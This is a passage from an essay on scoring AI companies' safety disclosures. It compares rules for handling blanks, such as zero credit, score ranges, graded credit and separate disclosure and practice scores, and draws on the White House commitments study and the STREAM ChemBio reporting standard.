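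Giving half credit for blanks doesn't change the published order, except that it breaks the tie between Meta and Amazon. Meta moves ahead because it has three blanks and Amazon has two. Amazon would then fall behind for disclosing one more practice, which would be hard to explain to the company.

The ranges show which parts of the published order depend on undisclosed practices. Google could overtake Anthropic, Meta could overtake Microsoft, and the tie between Meta and Amazon could break either way. No other pair could switch places, but some could tie. For example, OpenAI would tie with Google if Google had both of its undisclosed practices and OpenAI did not have its one undisclosed practice.

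None of these figures is evidence that Meta protects its weights as well as Microsoft does. The calculation uses only what the researchers had gathered by the end of 2024. It also treats disclosures as fixed, although the companies might have published less if they had expected half a point for saying nothing.

The result also depends on other choices. Anthropic's 24 points include four default points for watermarking. Dropping those four indicators along with the three on weights would leave it with 18 out of 23, or 78.3%, behind Google, which would still have 81.5%.

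Apart from Palantir's default points, the three indicators produced 37 zeros. For about 23 of them, the researchers' published justification is that they found nothing relevant. For the other 14 or so, they found something related that fell short, such as Cohere's limits on access to its infrastructure. Meta said in 2023 that it intended to set up insider-threat detection, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. The stated intention suggests that Meta didn't have this detection at the time, so the top of its range may be too high.

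#### When the range covers everything

The zero-credit rule also applies to indicators unrelated to model weights. If every zero on the 23 indicators outside public reporting were treated as unknown, OpenAI's range would be 83.3% to 93.3%, Anthropic's 80% to 100% and Amazon's 66.7% to 96.7%. The ranges of all six Forum members would overlap, so the companies couldn't be ranked. Apple, which came last with 4 points out of 30, could have scored anywhere from 13.3% to 80%, possibly higher than Google.

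That is hard to believe, and a modest assumption rules it out. Six of Apple's zeros concern watermarking and rewards for finding flaws, which do little good unless outsiders know about them. If the rater accepts these six zeros, Apple's range narrows to 13.3% to 60%, which puts it below every Forum member.

Manski emphasises that stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but also give readers more reason to doubt the result. The zero-credit rule is the extreme case, because it assumes every blank is a zero and so reduces the range to a single number. A rater who publishes ranges can make different assumptions for different indicators and state them, as in Apple's case. But the rater could also choose assumptions that favour a particular company, so it's best to settle them before collecting the evidence.

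### Partial credit for partial evidence

Giving half a point for incomplete evidence is much easier to defend than giving half a point for no disclosure. Ranking Digital Rights gave 50 points out of 100 when a company's disclosure met only part of a requirement, and zero when researchers found no disclosure. Publish What You Fund's *Indicators used and scoring approach* describes an index of how openly aid organisations publish information. On 22 of the index's 35 indicators, the score depends partly on format. Information in a PDF scores lower than the same information in a machine-readable format, because outsiders find it harder to use and compare.

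Raters must be strict about what counts as partial evidence. If each of the 14 related but insufficient disclosures in the White House study had earned half a point, IBM's score would have risen from 53.3% to 58.3% because it sells security services to other companies. Meta would have gained 1.5 points, partly for an intention it had not fulfilled. Cohere's access limits are a better candidate for partial credit, since they probably give its weights some protection.

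A rater of AI companies could award credit in several steps instead of one. A bare claim might earn 0.1 points, an account detailed enough for outsiders to check 0.6, and an attested finding that the practice exists and works 1. The first step has to be small. Suppose a full point is worth 10 to a company. If a bare claim earns half a point, a company without the practice can gain 5 by writing one false sentence. At 0.1 points it gains only 1, which may not be worth the risk of exposure.

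On this scale, a company with secret security measures could still earn full marks through an attestation. A small company that can't afford one could get 0.6 for most practices by describing them well, but not for those it has good reason to keep secret.

#### How STREAM handles sensitive details

The closest precedent in AI is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out 28 criteria for what a company's published report should contain, and a report gets 1, 0.5 or 0 on each. To earn the half point, a report must include everything on a list of minimum contents, so a company can't earn it by mentioning a subject vaguely.

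The standard lets a company leave dangerous details out of its report without losing credit if it confirms in the report that it has given those specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. That party must also provide an attestation about them. Claiming that the details are sensitive isn't enough. For some criteria, the company can also publish a redacted version. For example, it can black out the name of a virus in a sample test question, as long as readers can still see how difficult the question is.

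Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave inapplicable criteria a separate mark and left them out of the totals. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a different test. The Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test.

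No report included a sample question or an adequate account of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's full abilities. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold details of their testing methods because these could help attackers or competitors, and recommend sharing them with a third party who can vouch for the method. All three reports came out before the standard, so their low scores don't show whether companies would share details confidentially if they knew it earned credit.

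The study also shows why a detailed account deserves more credit than a bare result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, had both scored 59% on a virology test that required picking one correct answer, which made it look as if there had been no progress. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later used a harder version that required picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment. But a rater who gave full credit for publishing "59%" would have rewarded a figure from which readers could learn little about the model's progress.

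Each extra step on a scale gives scorers another boundary to disagree about. The White House study's two scorers often disagreed even on yes-or-no scores. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit disagreement by having five people score two reports with a draft of the standard, then clarifying its wording. Reed and colleagues still had to settle a few disagreements by majority vote.

#### Two scores instead of one

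STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, and that the score shouldn't be used directly to judge whether a model is safe. A scorecard meant to cover both subjects can give each company one score for disclosure and another for its practices.

Larkfield, the invented company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing, would get 0% for disclosure and a range of 0% to 100% for its practices. A company that admits to having no safety practices would get 100% for disclosure and 0% for practices. Both results are accurate, but the second is much more useful to a customer. The disclosure score still pressures Larkfield to publish, so the practice score doesn't have to include zeros that may be false.

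Companies could still inflate the disclosure score by publishing many harmless facts, unless raters give more weight to the facts that matter for safety. For the practice score, raters need to judge how good a practice is as well as whether it exists. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. But they give supporting quotations and reasons for each of their 780 scores, which someone could use to separate criteria that a company never mentions from those it covers weakly.

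### Which number readers quote

No rule does best on every measure, and the most accurate ones tend to be the hardest to read.

| Rule for a blank | When it is accurate | Reason to disclose | How a company can exploit it | Ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero credit | Few silent companies have the practice | Strong | Write documents without changing its conduct | One number |
| Fixed fraction | About that fraction of silent companies have it | Weaker | Stay silent about what it lacks | One number |
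| Estimated probability | The rater's estimates are good | Weak for common practices | Rely on the reputation of its industry | One number, hard to explain |
| Peer average | Silent companies resemble the others | None if it is below average | Hide poor results | One number |
| Dropped indicator | The company does as well on the blanks as elsewhere | None for weak practices | Publish only its strengths | One number, easily misread |
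| Score range | Whenever the evidence itself is right | Raises the low end | Never admit that a practice is absent | Two numbers |
| "Unknown" and coverage | The labels are accurate, but the overall score may not be | Depends on whether readers mind low coverage | Stay silent if unknowns don't lower its score | A score and a percentage |
| Separate scores | When raters handle blanks well in the practice score | Strong for the disclosure score | Publish easy but unimportant facts | Two scores |
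| Graded credit | The steps match how reliable each kind of evidence is | Strong at every step | Make cheap claims, if they earn much | One number, with a long rubric |

The usual objection to ranges is that readers will ignore them. A journalist with room for one figure has to choose a point in the range, which brings back one of the simpler rules. The low end gives undisclosed practices zero credit, the midpoint gives them half credit, and the high end gives them full credit. Meta's score on the White House promises could therefore be reported as 66.7%, 71.7% or 76.7%, and a company's press office would presumably prefer the highest.

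This is a fair objection to publishing a range without a headline figure, but raters can choose that figure themselves. They could lead with the low end and describe it as what the company has shown, for example "at least 67%", though some newspapers would still drop "at least". The zero-credit rule gives the same number, but this wording is supported by the evidence and allows for undisclosed practices.

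A warning is less likely to get separated from a grade if it is part of the grade. The credit-rating agency S&P used to add "pi" to ratings based only on public information, without the usual in-depth meetings with a borrower's managers. Investors could see from the rating itself that it rested on less evidence. The Future of Life Institute could put a similar mark on the grades of the four companies that ignored its 2026 survey, including all three that received failing grades.
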